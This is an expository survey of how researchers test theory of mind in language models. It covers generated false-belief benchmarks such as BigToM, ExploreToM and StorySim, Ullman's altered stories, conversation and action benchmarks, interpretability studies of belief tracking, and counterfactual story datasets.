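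In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (October 2026) reported more recent Hi-ToM scores for small open models: 41% for Llama-3.1-8B, 41% for Qwen-2.5-7B and 33% for GPT-oss-20B. Guessing among the 15 options would give about 7%. When the prompt also contained up to four answered questions from the same group of stories, the first two models rose to about 60% and GPT-oss to 40%. Saxena and colleagues caution that this improvement doesn't prove the models already had the knowledge they needed. These results also don't show how the strongest current models would do.

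### Letting a model write the sentences

Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*, had GPT-4 write stories that were more varied and less dull than those about rooms and containers. GPT-4 filled in a causal template, writing one sentence for each slot. The slots include what a character wants, what she sees, an event that changes the situation, and two alternative sentences, one in which she notices the event and one in which she doesn't. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. A program then joins the sentences. If it includes the one where Noor sees the swap, the answer is almond milk, and otherwise it is oat milk. The benchmark, BigToM, has 5,000 items, 25 from each of 200 filled-in templates.

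A model that overlooked the swap would answer "oat milk" in both versions and get the false-belief one right by accident. Gandhi and colleagues therefore count a correct false-belief answer only if the model also gets the true-belief version right.

The drawback is that the answer key now depends on GPT-4 having written what the template asked for. Two of the researchers checked 100 templates and judged that 92% and 96% of them followed the assigned structure. Gandhi and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the tests contain errors of common sense. They argue that testing GPT-4 on stories it wrote need not be circular, because a model can write each plausible step of a story and still fail to infer a step that the program has left out. They also had Claude 2 write a set of stories, and GPT-4 scored about as well on that set as on its own, and better than Claude 2 did. This is good evidence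 that GPT-4 had no special advantage on its own stories, though all models might still find model-written stories easier than human ones.

BigToM's hardest questions require inferring a character's belief from her actions. Mei, a pearl diver, spots an oyster that she believes contains a pearl. An octopus opens it, revealing that it is empty, and swims away. Mei then dives down to collect it. According to the key, she still believes it contains a pearl. People agreed with the key on only 72% of such false-belief items and 82% of the true-belief ones. Gandhi and colleagues attribute this to unavoidable uncertainty about whether the character found out what had happened. As with Tom's motives, the template fixes an answer that the text doesn't quite settle. GPT-4, given no examples, got both versions right 40% of the time, and some of its errors may be due to the questions.

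### Searching for stories that a model gets wrong

ExploreToM goes back to computing every answer by rule, but with many more kinds of action. Characters can change an object's condition, carry it to another room, or tell each other things. A programmer has to write the belief updates for each kind of action by hand, which would be impractical if every verb needed its own. Sclar and colleagues observe that many verbs are equivalent for this purpose. Peeling an apple and covering it in chocolate both change something that anyone present can see, so the same rule works for both. They also added secret observers and people who are in the room but distracted. Witnesses therefore don't always know about each other, so the shortcut that solved every second-order question in the letter story no longer works.

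Since random stories are mostly easy, the program searches for hard ones. It builds a story three actions at a time and gives each partial story $s$ a cost, where lower is better:

$$f(s) = g(s) + h(s), \qquad h(s) = \alpha\,(1 - q).$$

Here $g(s)$ is the target model's accuracy on the questions about $s$, and $q$ is the share of 50 random continuations that meet the researcher's requirements, such as having exactly three characters. Sclar and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.1. If the model answers 40% of the questions correctly and 20 of the 50 continuations qualify, the total is $0.40 + 0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.46$. The program extends the stories with the lowest totals first, an approach based on the standard A* search algorithm.

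In December 2024 this search found stories on which GPT-4o scored 9% with one set of actions and Llama-3.1-70B scored 0% with another. These are the lowest of 18 results for each model, on stories that the program chose because the model was failing them. GPT-4o scored 61% on a random sample of belief questions from the stories found with GPT-4o as the target, and 68% on those found with Llama as the target. The 9% is therefore evidence that a program can find stories GPT-4o usually fails, but a poor measure of how often GPT-4o fails. Generating many stories and keeping the hardest worked almost as well as the search, with accuracy only two points higher.

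Sclar and colleagues then had a language model turn the bare events into more natural prose, one event at a time, with a model judge checking after each step that the recorded beliefs still held. When people checked 100 questions about the bare stories, their answers agreed with the key 99% of the time. For 100 questions about the rewritten stories, agreement fell to 89%, probably because the rewriting had introduced ambiguities that the model judge missed. The rewriting also made the stories easier, raising Llama's accuracy by 12 points, in part because the new prose sometimes stated outright what a character knew. Sclar and colleagues therefore test models only on the bare stories and use the rewritten ones for training.

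Sclar and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, meaning they trained the finished model further, on 79,700 questions with answers. Its score rose from 68% to 95% on ToMi, from 30% to 59% on Hi-ToM and from 75% to 81% on BigToM. On FANToM, a benchmark of long conversations, it stayed below 1%, which they attribute to the length of the texts. ToMi and Hi-ToM share ExploreToM's rooms, containers and belief rule, so the big gains there don't show whether the training helps on less similar tests, a question for a later section.

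### StorySim

StorySim, the generator built by Getachew and Saparov, separates the few events that determine the answer from all the others. A researcher writes a storyboard

$$D = (C, \phi, G, E, n),$$

where $C$ is the set of characters, $\phi$ is the action they perform (usually "enters"), $G$ is a graph showing which locations can be reached from which, $E$ is a list of events that must happen at particular times, and $n$ is the total number of events. The program fills in everything else at random, as long as the result is consistent with $G$ and $E$.

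For example, let $C$ be Mara, Tom and Ines, let $G$ be a hallway and three rooms that all connect to each other, and let $n = 7$. $E$ requires that Mara and Tom meet in room 1, that Tom then goes to room 2 in front of her, and that he later goes to room 3 without her. Everyone starts in the hallway, and when someone leaves a place, the others there see where that person is going.

| | Event | Source | Tom is in | Mara thinks Tom is in |
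|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mara enters room 1 | storyboard | hallway | hallway |
| 2 | Tom enters room 1 | storyboard | room 1 | room 1 |
| 3 | Tom enters room 2 | storyboard | room 2 | room 2 |
| 4 | Ines enters room 3 | random | room 2 | room 2 |
| 5 | Ines enters the hallway | random | room 2 | room 2 |
| 6 | Tom enters room 3 | storyboard | room 3 | room 2 |
| 7 | Ines enters room 2 | random | room 3 | room 2 |

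The answer to "Where does Mara think Tom is?" is room 2. Wrong answers also help identify the reader's mistake. A reader who goes by Tom's latest move will say room 3, and one who remembers only where he and Mara met will say room 1.

The *mislead distance* is the number of events between the last move that Mara sees Tom make and the move that she misses. In this example, it is two. A researcher can change it to 30 without changing the rest of the storyboard, which would be very laborious if the stories were written by hand. When Getachew and Saparov instead asked GPT-4 to write stories to such specifications, it often failed to follow them.

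Each belief question also has a matched question about events alone. For the story above, it would be "When Mara was in the same room as Tom, where did Tom go?" The answer is again room 2. If a model does well on the event question and badly on the belief question about the same story, losing track of the rooms can't fully explain its errors on the belief question. A third version replaces the characters with objects that somebody moves.

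The two questions aren't perfectly matched, however, because the event question directs the reader to the moment when Mara and Tom were together, while the belief question leaves the reader to work out that this moment matters. The difference between the two scores therefore measures that one step. The step could be called theory of mind, since it requires knowing that people learn about things by being there, or it could be called knowing which line of the story to look up.

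### What StorySim found

The 12 students averaged 96%, so StorySim's task is not obscure. Getachew and Saparov gave GPT-4 and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 the classic Sally-Anne story, told in five events, and both scored 100%. On random stories of the same length, GPT-4 scored 75% and R1 scored 87%. Getachew and Saparov conclude that Sally-Anne is no longer a good test. Contamination is the most likely reason for the drop, though the random stories also differ from Sally-Anne in content, which could account for some of it. Researchers have found similar drops after altering the classic stories by hand.

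The main comparison used 100 stories of 100 events each, with second-order questions and a mislead distance of 30. All the models except GPT-4, R1 and Llama 3.2 did better on the event question than on the belief question. The gap was especially large for GPT-5.4, the newest model tested, which followed events very well but struggled with beliefs. Models released since GPT-5.4 would have to be tested separately.

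ExploreToM found the opposite. Questions with the same answer for every character, which require only state tracking, were harder than questions whose answers differed between characters. GPT-4o scored 37% on the first kind and 58% on the second. But the search had selected those stories for low accuracy on both kinds combined, and it could achieve this through whichever kind the model more easily got wrong. StorySim's comparison is cleaner because its stories are random apart from the storyboard and its two questions have the same answer.

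Getachew and Saparov expected models to be misled by Tom's latest move, especially when it came long after the one Mara saw, but they found no such effect of mislead distance. Apart from failures to answer, the most common error was to name the first place where the two characters had been together (room 1 in the example). The reasoning model o3-mini was the best of six models on first-order questions but the worst on second-order ones, where it made this error far more often than GPT-4 or R1.

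Many of the failures had little to do with beliefs. GPT-4 often replied that there was not enough information, and R1 often reached its length limit before it finished reasoning. In one case, R1 went through the moves one by one, wrongly concluded that the story contained mistakes about a character called Georgia, started again, and reached the limit while listing event 54. R1's scores improved at larger mislead distances largely because it reached the limit less often, so a reader who saw only the accuracy curve could easily mistake the improvement for a finding about theory of mind.

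The flat prose had little effect on accuracy. Getachew and Saparov tested GPT-4 on two other settings, in which people jump in and out of holes in a field or join conference calls, and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase the stories in all three settings. Paraphrasing clearly lowered accuracy in only one setting, and only at small mislead distances.

They describe the chance that any of their stories was already in a model's training data as astronomically small. This must be right for the exact stories, but random generation doesn't prevent training on the format. The code is public, so a developer could train a model on a million new stories of the same kind.

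### The belief rule and the thin worlds

All these generators assume, as the letter story does, that a character keeps believing what she last saw. They have no rules for forgetting, guessing or growing suspicious, so their characters can't do these things, though real people do.

Designers usually respond by stating the rule. He and colleagues print their assumptions with each story. StorySim's prompt explains who can see whom and adds that there is enough information to answer every question. GPT-4's claim that information is missing is therefore wrong under the test's rules, although without that assurance, someone who accepts only what a text strictly entails could defend it. Stating the rule makes the answer key fair, but it also changes the test, because a model could follow the printed instructions, find the last event that Mara witnessed and copy out the location without any grasp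 of how people form beliefs. The high human agreement with the answer keys shows that the rule fits how people read these particular stories, but it can't show that the rule describes how people think.

The other common complaint is that too little happens in these worlds. Sclar and colleagues concede that their characters don't act from goals and that the supported actions simplify real life. They defend the restriction to knowledge and belief by arguing that it gives unambiguous answers across cultures, which questions about emotions might not.

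Some of StorySim's sample stories show that answers become less certain when a generator asks about more than the events it lists. In one, Frank goes from room 2 to the hallway to room 4, Bob makes the same moves shortly after him, and the question is whom Bob is clearly trying to follow. Frank is the natural answer, but Bob might just be going the same way. In another, James asks Kevin how anyone could like the painting in front of them, and the question is who, from Kevin's perspective, probably doesn't enjoy paintings. The expected answer is presumably James, though he has objected to only one painting. The program still prints an exact key for both stories, but the answers depend on somebody's decision about what following or disliking looks like, which isn't in the list of events.

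### Asking for all the beliefs at once

A correct answer about Mara doesn't show whether the model is also right about Tom and Ines. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) asks models to list all the relevant facts in a story and what each character believes about them and about one another. A second task gives the model the list of beliefs and asks it to label each one in seven ways, such as whether it is true and who has access to the information. The stories are 895 short social situations from an earlier benchmark, ToMBench, and include hints, faux pas and attempts at persuasion. They are much richer than program-generated stories, but no program has tracked the beliefs in them.

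Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score for listing beliefs, 61.6 out of 100, on a measure that penalises both missing and unwarranted beliefs. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best labelling accuracy, at 86%. Models were better at listing the facts of a story than at saying who believed what, and they had particular trouble labelling who had access to which information. Bawatneh and colleagues also found cases in which a model answered all the ordinary questions about a story correctly but credited a character with knowing about something that happened in their absence. Conversely, Gemma-3 27B came second at listing beliefs but last of nine models on the ordinary questions.

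The absolute scores are less reliable than these contrasts, because a model wrote the answer key. Bawatneh and colleagues had people annotate 21 stories in full, then used the model that agreed best with them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to annotate the other 895. On the 21 stories, Claude's lists scored 72.9 against the human ones. GPT-5 then judged whether each belief on a tested model's list matched one in the key. When Llama-3.3 70B was the judge instead, scores rose by 14 to 19 points, although the ranking barely changed. GPT-5 is the better judge, agreeing with people on 88% of decisions against Llama's 76%, but scores that depend this much on the judge don't show how complete a model's picture of the characters is. The same task on a generated story would need neither an annotator nor a judge, because the program already records every belief and a model could fill in the table for Mara, Tom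 and Ines one cell at a time.

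## Altered belief stories and tests of what models use to answer them

A model can fill in a table of beliefs correctly without using the facts that make the answers correct. To find out which facts it uses, researchers take a story with a known answer, change one thing and ask again. If the story is changed so that Ines stays in the room for the second move, she believes the letter is in the vase. A model that still answers "coat" has not taken her presence into account.

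### The bag of popcorn

In February 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 solved false-belief tasks about as well as nine-year-old children. In one of his stories, which works like the one about Maxi's chocolate, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box. In another, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and can't see inside. Kosinski gave the model the start of a sentence about what Sam believes is in the bag and measured the probability of each possible next word. GPT-3.5 assigned "chocolate" a probability of 99%, and in the cat story it assigned "basket" 98%.

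In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) changed the two stories in eight ways, each of which removes the character's reason for being wrong.

| Change to the story | What the character should believe | GPT-3.5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | popcorn | chocolate (95%) |
| Sam can't read | not chocolate | chocolate (98%) |
| A friend she trusts has told Sam that it's popcorn | popcorn | chocolate (97%) |
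| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | popcorn | chocolate (87%) |
| The cat's containers are transparent | new place | old place (94%) |
| The cat is on the containers, and John looks around | new place | old place (97%) |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | new place | old place (97%) |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | new place | old place (99%) |

GPT-3.5 gave the original story's answer every time, with almost as much confidence as before. It did better on one indirect question about Sam's belief. When completing a sentence that said she was delighted to find the transparent bag because she loves eating a certain food, GPT-3.5 preferred "popcorn" to "chocolate" by 58% to 36%. Ullman had first reported the opposite result, then traced it to an extra space in the prompt, so the answer is poor evidence for or against theory of mind.

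Some of these answer keys are easier to dispute than others. All the stories about the cat keep Kosinski's closing remark that John doesn't know what happened while he was away, so in the version with the phone call, a careful reader could conclude that John knows Mark's plan but not whether Mark carried it out. There is no such doubt about Sam, who filled the bag herself, or Mark, who moved the cat.

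Eight failures can matter even alongside a long list of passes. Ullman illustrates this with a machine that answers a hundred easy multiplications correctly and then fails completely on 213 × 261. Its average score would be over 99%, but the one failure suggests that it has memorised answers and never learned to multiply.

Kosinski argued that either the tests are valid and models that pass them have theory of mind, or the models lack it and psychologists must rethink the tests. Ullman rejects this choice because people judge a mind by both its answers and how it produces them. For example, a recorded voice that wishes us a nice day isn't being kind. The same test can therefore be good evidence about a child and poor evidence about a model that has read vastly more text. This argument would hold even for a model that passed every altered story, but it means that whether the model has theory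 of mind depends on what happens inside it.

In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) investigated why models fail the transparent-bag story. They made small changes to the story, each testing a different explanation. Their results suggest that models often fail to infer that someone who sees a transparent container recognises what is in it. A model could therefore reason well from beliefs to actions and still fail because it did not make this everyday inference. Whether this counts as a failure of theory of mind is debatable, since Ullman considers reasoning about what people can perceive to be part of theory of mind.

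The dispute continued as models improved. The final version of Kosinski's paper (2024) tested 11 models on 40 hand-written tasks, and GPT-4 did best, scoring 75%. The same year, Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched people on false-belief tasks and beat them at understanding irony. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that these tasks came from earlier publications, which GPT-4's training data probably included. *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, by Shapira and colleagues, found more weaknesses through stress tests. Its title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language.

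None of these studies settles whether fragility distinguishes models from people. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) cites a finding by Strachan and colleagues that adults sometimes fail altered versions too.

### Reasoning models and the altered stories

Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tests whether these models withstand Ullman's changes. It uses a new story for each change, because newer models might have been trained on the published ones. The bag became a shoebox full of toys, and the cat became a flower that belongs to a boy called Adu.

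An answer earned full marks if both it and the explanation were right, and half marks if the explanation came close or the model corrected itself when asked why. The table gives average scores from 0 to 1. The first column covers ten questions about five stories, and the others cover two questions about one story each. (There are no published scores for the eighth story, about the person who moved the object.)

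| Model | Five other stories | Transparent containers | "On" instead of "in" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, reasoning on | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok-3-mini | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Claude, reasoning off | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |

Reasoning clearly helped Claude, though five stories are a very small test. The comparison may understate the benefit because, when reasoning was off, the researchers asked Claude to explain its answers, which gave it a second chance. In one case, it first answered that Jake would believe a label he had written himself, then changed its answer when asked why.

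De Haan and colleagues suggest that models fail the last two stories because the reader has to picture the scene. I'd first check whether the answer key is right. In Ullman's "on" story, John looks around the room before the question is asked. In the new version, Adu just comes in, not knowing what happened while he was away. A reader could reasonably answer that Adu expects the flower to be where he left it, at least until he looks. Ullman reported that GPT-3.5 failed the transparent-container story even when John looked carefully around the room, so the version with that detail would be a fairer test of newer models.

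Claude's reasoning about the flower called the story a classic false-belief task. If models do this too readily, they should do well when a character is wrong and badly when the character is right. That pattern appears in scores that de Haan and colleagues reproduce from *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2025), on a reworded version of ToMi:

| Model | False-belief questions | True-belief questions | Average |
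|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.0% | 59.5% | 68.3% |
| o1-preview | 100% | 36.0% | 68.0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |

A benchmark with only false-belief questions would have given o1-preview a perfect score. These scores complicate the conclusion that reasoning makes models more robust, since much of the gain on one kind of question came with a loss on the other. But they are for models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer models may not show the same pattern.

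De Haan and colleagues also argue that reasoning training helps models find solutions they could already reach, without adding a new kind of reasoning. Their experiment can't establish this because it doesn't include the models as they were before that training. It does include Claude with reasoning switched off, but that model had already been trained to reason.

### Longer stories and conversations

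When models passed the early tests, researchers also wrote harder ones. *FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) uses conversations because a narrator often gives the answer away by mentioning who didn't see what. It has 256 conversations written by a language model, with about 10,000 questions. In one, Kailey goes to get coffee and comes back after her friends have mentioned that Linda's dog is a golden retriever. Asked what breed Kailey thinks the dog is, a model should answer that she doesn't know.

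FANToM has six types of question for each such fact. Two are about what a character believes, one multiple-choice and one open-ended. The other four are about who knows the fact. The model must either list everyone who knows it or answer yes or no for each person, and it does each of these once without being told the fact and once after being told it. The correct answers to all six depend on who was there. A model that picks the right belief for Kailey but lists her among those who know the breed gives contradictory answers, and Kim and colleagues call its success on the first question "illusory".

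FANToM's strictest comparison with people gives credit for a set of questions about a fact only if every answer is right, leaving out the free-form question. Graduate students got 87.5% of 32 sets right. GPT-4, reasoning step by step, scored 26.6% in June 2023 and 14.8% in October, although both runs used a version with the same name. A small model that the researchers trained on other FANToM conversations scored 53.7%. It matched people on individual types of question but was much less consistent.

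Two other benchmarks involve physical actions. MMToM-QA has 600 questions about what someone moving around a home believes or is trying to get. MuMa-ToM has 900 examples in which several people act and talk. Both can include video, but the experiments below use text.

### Giving the record-keeping to a program

Yi and colleagues separate state-tracking errors from errors about beliefs with a program in a system called PDDL-MIND. The system also allows for a third source of error, misreading an event in the story. PDDL stands for Planning Domain Definition Language, a notation for the preconditions and effects of actions.

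The researchers first write a fixed set of rules for seven actions: *move*, *open*, *close*, *grab*, *drop*, *tell* and *ask*. (The published code has *hear* in place of *ask*.) The system then answers a question in four steps:

1. A language model reads the description of the setting and writes down where everyone and everything is.
2. The model turns the narrative into a list of actions.
3. An ordinary program goes through the list. If an action is possible, the program carries it out and updates the record, and otherwise it ignores the action.
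4. The model receives the record and answers the question.

In one MMToM-QA story, Karen opens and closes the fridge, then the microwave, which contains a bag of chips. The rule for *open* requires Karen to be where the microwave is. Once she opens it, the program adds the chips to the list of things she has seen. If the model had listed her opening a cabinet in another room, the program would have rejected that step.

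Yi and colleagues also tested a version that stops after the second step, so the model gets a list of actions but no checked record. The table gives GPT-4o's scores. The first row shows its score with ordinary step-by-step reasoning about the story.

| What GPT-4o receives | MMToM-QA | MuMa-ToM | FANToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story only | 61.4% | 41.8% | 45.3% |
| List of actions | 77.4% | 79.6% | 74.7% |
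| Checked record | 88.3% | 88.8% | 78.5% |
| *People, for comparison* | 82.5% | 93.5% | 87.5% |

On FANToM, the main results give PDDL-MIND 80.0% with GPT-4o, but a comparison of models in the same paper gives GPT-4o 78.5% and Kimi-K2, a Chinese open model, 80.0%. The most likely explanation is that Kimi's score was entered in the main results by mistake. If so, the 74.7% for the list of actions may also be Kimi's.

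The human score on FANToM isn't comparable with the others either. The 87.5% is the share of question sets that Kim and colleagues' students answered entirely correctly, though Yi and colleagues describe it as an average over individual questions. The students' average on individual questions must be at least as high, so the remaining gap is probably wider than it looks.

On all three benchmarks, GPT-4o improves more from rewriting the story as a list of actions than from the program that then tracks the state. The list adds 16 points on MMToM-QA and 38 on MuMa-ToM, and the program's checked record then adds another 11 and 9.

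Yi and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks mainly test parsing (turning the story into events) and state tracking. Their error check might seem to contradict this. They inspected 40 questions that the full system still got wrong, 20 from each of the two action benchmarks, and attributed 13 to a faulty record and 27 to faulty reasoning from a correct one. One of the 27 is Karen's story, in which GPT-4o had to judge whether she was more likely looking for chips or a remote control. She saw the chips and left them, which points to the remote control, but GPT-4o chose the chips.

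The two findings are compatible because the 40 errors were sampled from those that remained after the record had eliminated most of the others. With the record, GPT-4o's error rate on MMToM-QA fell from 38.6% to 11.7%. If two thirds of the remaining errors are reasoning errors, they affect about 8% of all questions, which is equivalent to roughly a fifth of the errors GPT-4o made without the record. On MuMa-ToM the same calculation gives about an eighth.

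But this assumes that the record removed only errors of parsing or tracking. A clear list of what Karen saw and didn't take could also make it easier to work out what she wants, even for a model that had followed the story correctly. The MMToM-QA results make this a real possibility, because the record mostly helped models infer what people want. GPT-4o's score on belief questions rose only from 85.3% to 91.0%, while its score on goal questions rose from 43.5% to 85.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't improve at all on belief questions, but its score on goal questions rose from 51.5% to 89.0%.

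### Is state tracking part of theory of mind?

Yi and colleagues distinguish state tracking from inference, calling it bookkeeping. A short program can track state without understanding people. Kim and colleagues, following work in psychology, hold that a theory-of-mind test should rule out shortcuts. If state tracking counts as a shortcut, these benchmarks mostly test something other than theory of mind.

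The opposing view is that the program's record already contains a good deal of theory of mind. It can list what each character has seen and heard only because the researchers wrote rules for how people come to know things. Answering a false-belief question mostly requires recognising that people know about events they witnessed but not those they missed, which the youngest children in Wimmer and Perner's study failed to do.

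The table for the letter story puts the two kinds of tracking in separate columns. One column gives the letter's location, which someone could fill in without any idea of a mind. The other three record who saw each event, which matters only to someone who knows that seeing affects belief. It seems reasonable to call tracking the location separate from theory of mind, and tracking who saw each event the simplest part of it.

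PDDL-MIND gives the model both the locations and the lists of what people had seen, so we can't tell from its results how much each contributed. Testing a version without the lists would help separate their effects. FANToM is an extreme case, because nobody moves any objects and the record consists almost entirely of who heard what. For the question of who knows the breed of Linda's dog, that record is close to being the answer.

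Most models did better on StorySim's questions about events than on its matched questions about beliefs, which also suggests that following the events isn't enough to answer the belief questions. The boundary between following events and reasoning about mental states is less clear in richer stories. Yi and colleagues note that a program tracking what happens when someone hides something might need a variable for how much that person minds being discovered.

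### Swapping activity between matched stories

Researchers can't tell from accuracy which of these things a model does, but they can look inside models whose weights (the numbers set by training) are public. These models process text in layers. At each layer, the model has a long list of numbers for every word or piece of a word, and components called attention heads carry information from earlier words to later ones. The numbers for the last word determine what the model writes next.

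In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) ran models on pairs of matched stories and copied some of the model's internal activations from one run into the other. In the main story, Bob fills an opaque container with beer, then Carla fills another with coffee. When asked what Carla believes her container holds, the model answers "coffee". In the matched story, Carla goes first and fills hers with tea, so the answer is "tea".

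Suppose we copy the numbers for the last word from the tea story into the coffee story. If they already contain the answer, the model will say "tea". Llama-3-70B did so in all 80 cases when the researchers copied from layers after 56. When they copied from layers 34 to 52, the model instead said "beer", which is not the correct answer to either story. These layers contain something like "the first drink", because Carla's drink comes first in the tea story. They don't yet contain the drink itself, so the model gives the first drink in the coffee story, which is beer.

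Prakash and colleagues call the underlying mechanism a *lookback*. It works like a cloakroom ticket: the model attaches a number to an item when it first appears, keeps a copy of the number, and later uses the copy to fetch the item. In Llama-3-70B the steps are as follows:

1. In layers 20 to 34, the model marks each character and object as first or second.
2. In layers 33 to 38, these marks appear at the word for the drink, so that "coffee" carries the information that it belongs with the second character and the second container.
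3. The question brings copies of the marks for Carla and her container to the last word, where the model matches them with those at the drink. The result is still only a position, such as "second drink".
4. Between layers 52 and 56, the model uses that position to fetch the word "coffee".

So far this is a way of looking up who did what, and would work equally well for questions that don't mention beliefs. A third lookback matters more for theory of mind. The researchers added sentences specifying whether Bob could see what Carla was doing. If he couldn't, the right answer about her drink was "unknown". They then copied numbers from a story in which he could see her into one in which he couldn't.

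Copying the activations for the sentence about visibility in layers 10 to 23 changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the drink. Copying the activations for the question and answer had the same effect after layer 31. Between those ranges, the answer changed only when both sets were copied. We'd expect this if the model had split the information into two parts that have to match, since changing only one would leave a mismatch.

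The prediction of "beer" makes this strong evidence, because it is hard to see why a model that had only memorised Sally-Anne stories would give that answer. The researchers found similar mechanisms in two other models and in stories from BigToM. But their main stories were very simple, and they analysed only cases the model had answered correctly. The text also states explicitly who can see whom, so the experiment doesn't show how a model would infer this from people entering and leaving rooms.

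### Photographs and Python

Sahin and colleagues asked whether the parts of a model that handle false beliefs are specific to minds. In one of their stories, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue, and after she leaves, the owner drives it to Juniper Lane. Another version replaces Alice with a photograph taken before the truck moved, which is out of date just as her belief is but involves no mind. A third version uses the programming language Python. A Python program can make a separate copy of a list, which stays the same when the original changes, or give the list a second name, which always refers to the current version.

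For each version, the researchers wrote pairs of stories that differed in whether the belief, photograph or copy was out of date, in the correct answer, or in both. They copied the output of one attention head at a time between the model's runs on the two stories. In Qwen2.5-14B, a group of heads around layers 29 to 35 responded mainly to whether something was out of date, and a later group, in layers 36 to 46, responded mainly to the answer.

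The first group was much the same in all three versions. Across all 1,920 heads, the effects for beliefs had a correlation of 0.76 with those for photographs and 0.87 with those for code, where 1 would be a perfect match. The researchers also measured how these heads' outputs differed between up-to-date and out-of-date photographs, and added that difference while the model was reading about Alice. This shifted the model's answer towards the other location slightly more than the equivalent difference from belief stories did. The difference from code had about three quarters of the effect. Transfer in the other direction was weaker, as the difference from beliefs had 68% of the full effect on photographs and 36% on code.

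This favours the view that these models answer simple false-belief questions with general-purpose machinery for detecting that something is out of date. Human brains seem to differ, since one region responds more to false beliefs than to false photographs. But the models could also use separate machinery for the two cases at an earlier stage, because recognising that a person who has driven away can't see a truck is different from recognising that a photograph doesn't update. Sahin and colleagues measured the heads at the last word of the prompt, by which time the model may already have worked out that Alice missed the move.

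The study covers two models, three story templates and only first-order beliefs. Sahin and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't rule out mechanisms specific to beliefs. Ullman's transparent containers would be a useful next test. If a model fails that story, researchers could check whether these heads wrongly treat John's belief as out of date, or whether the mistake comes later.

### Switching off the parts that respond to stories

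All these tests put their questions in narrative form, so a score might also depend on how well a model handles stories in general. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (Liu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) looked for parts of three small models that are more active the more story-like a text is. The study measured how story-like a text is by averaging three ratings from 1 to 5, for how prominent the characters are, how clearly events follow one another, and how vividly the text creates a world. It then switched those parts off and compared the effect with switching off the same number of random parts.

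The strongest effects came from *features*, recurring patterns of activity that a separate program extracts from a model. When asked for a story about repairing a bicycle, Llama-3.1-8B normally wrote about someone who swerved to avoid a car and fell off. Without the features linked to characters, it wrote repair instructions instead.

Switching off all the story features also affected performance on some tests of understanding. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after subtracting the change from switching off random features.

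| Test | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right ending for a short story (English) | −9.1 | −6.4 |
| Questions about causes and effects in personal blog posts | −2.8 | −1.6 |
| Elementary science questions | +2.6 | −0.3 |

The losses on stories, without similar losses on science, suggest that models answer story tests partly with mechanisms they use less on other tests. If so, a model could do worse on a false-belief question in a story than on the same question in another format, for reasons unrelated to beliefs. Liu and colleagues didn't test false-belief questions, though, so this remains a guess.

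It is also unclear what the features represent. Automatically generated descriptions of many of them mention punctuation and the ends of sentences, which may be more common in stories. The random features were equal in number but not matched for layer or for how active they normally are, so some of the difference could come from switching off more active features. In Gemma, the loss on story endings also appeared in Russian, Chinese and Hindi, but in Llama it was clear only in English.

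## Tests that change an event and ask what would have followed

When Ullman made Sam's bag transparent, he wrote the new story himself, and the model only had to say what Sam would believe. A counterfactual question also requires the reader to work out what else would have been different. The person writing the answer key has to know this too, but the text usually can't settle it because it fits several causal models. Some researchers ask people to rewrite the ending. Others get a more definite answer by deciding what depends on what before they write the story. The answer is most definite when a program can run the events again.

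### Endings rewritten by people

Qin, Bosselut and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Story Reasoning and Generation*, built a dataset called TimeTravel from five-sentence stories about everyday life. One paid worker replaced the second sentence with something contrary to it. Another then changed the last three sentences as little as possible, so that the story made sense again. This produced 29,849 rewritten endings, including the one summarised here:

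| | Original story | Changed story |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alec's daughter wants more blocks. | (same) |
| 2 | Alec thinks blocks will make her more scientific. | Alec can't afford new blocks. |
| 3 | He buys some with letters on them. | He makes some with letters on them. |
| 4 | She spells words instead of building things. | She spells words. |
| 5 | He is glad that her verbal skills are growing. | (same) |

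Nothing in the story indicates that Alec can make blocks. He could have borrowed some plain ones, or his daughter could have gone without, and either ending would fit the changed sentence just as well. The handmade blocks better satisfy the instruction to change as little as possible because the rest of the story can stay as it was.

Qin and colleagues had a good reason to ask for minimal changes, because a model that writes a completely new ending hasn't shown that it knows which events depended on the change. But the ending that alters the text least isn't always the one that would have happened. Kit Fine made the same point about possible worlds with his Nixon example. Alec's unexplained carpentry plays a similar role to the small miracle that stops the missiles in that example.

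Researchers usually scored rewritten endings with BLEU, which counts the runs of words an ending shares with endings written by people. This works badly here because the human endings are close to the original, so a model can score well by copying the original and swapping a few nouns. In one story, a boy called Rob trips over another player in a soccer match, apologises, and then plays the best game of his life. In the changed version, he is learning the guitar instead. A GPT-2 model trained on human rewrites had Rob trip over the guitar during the song, apologise, and play the best song of his life.

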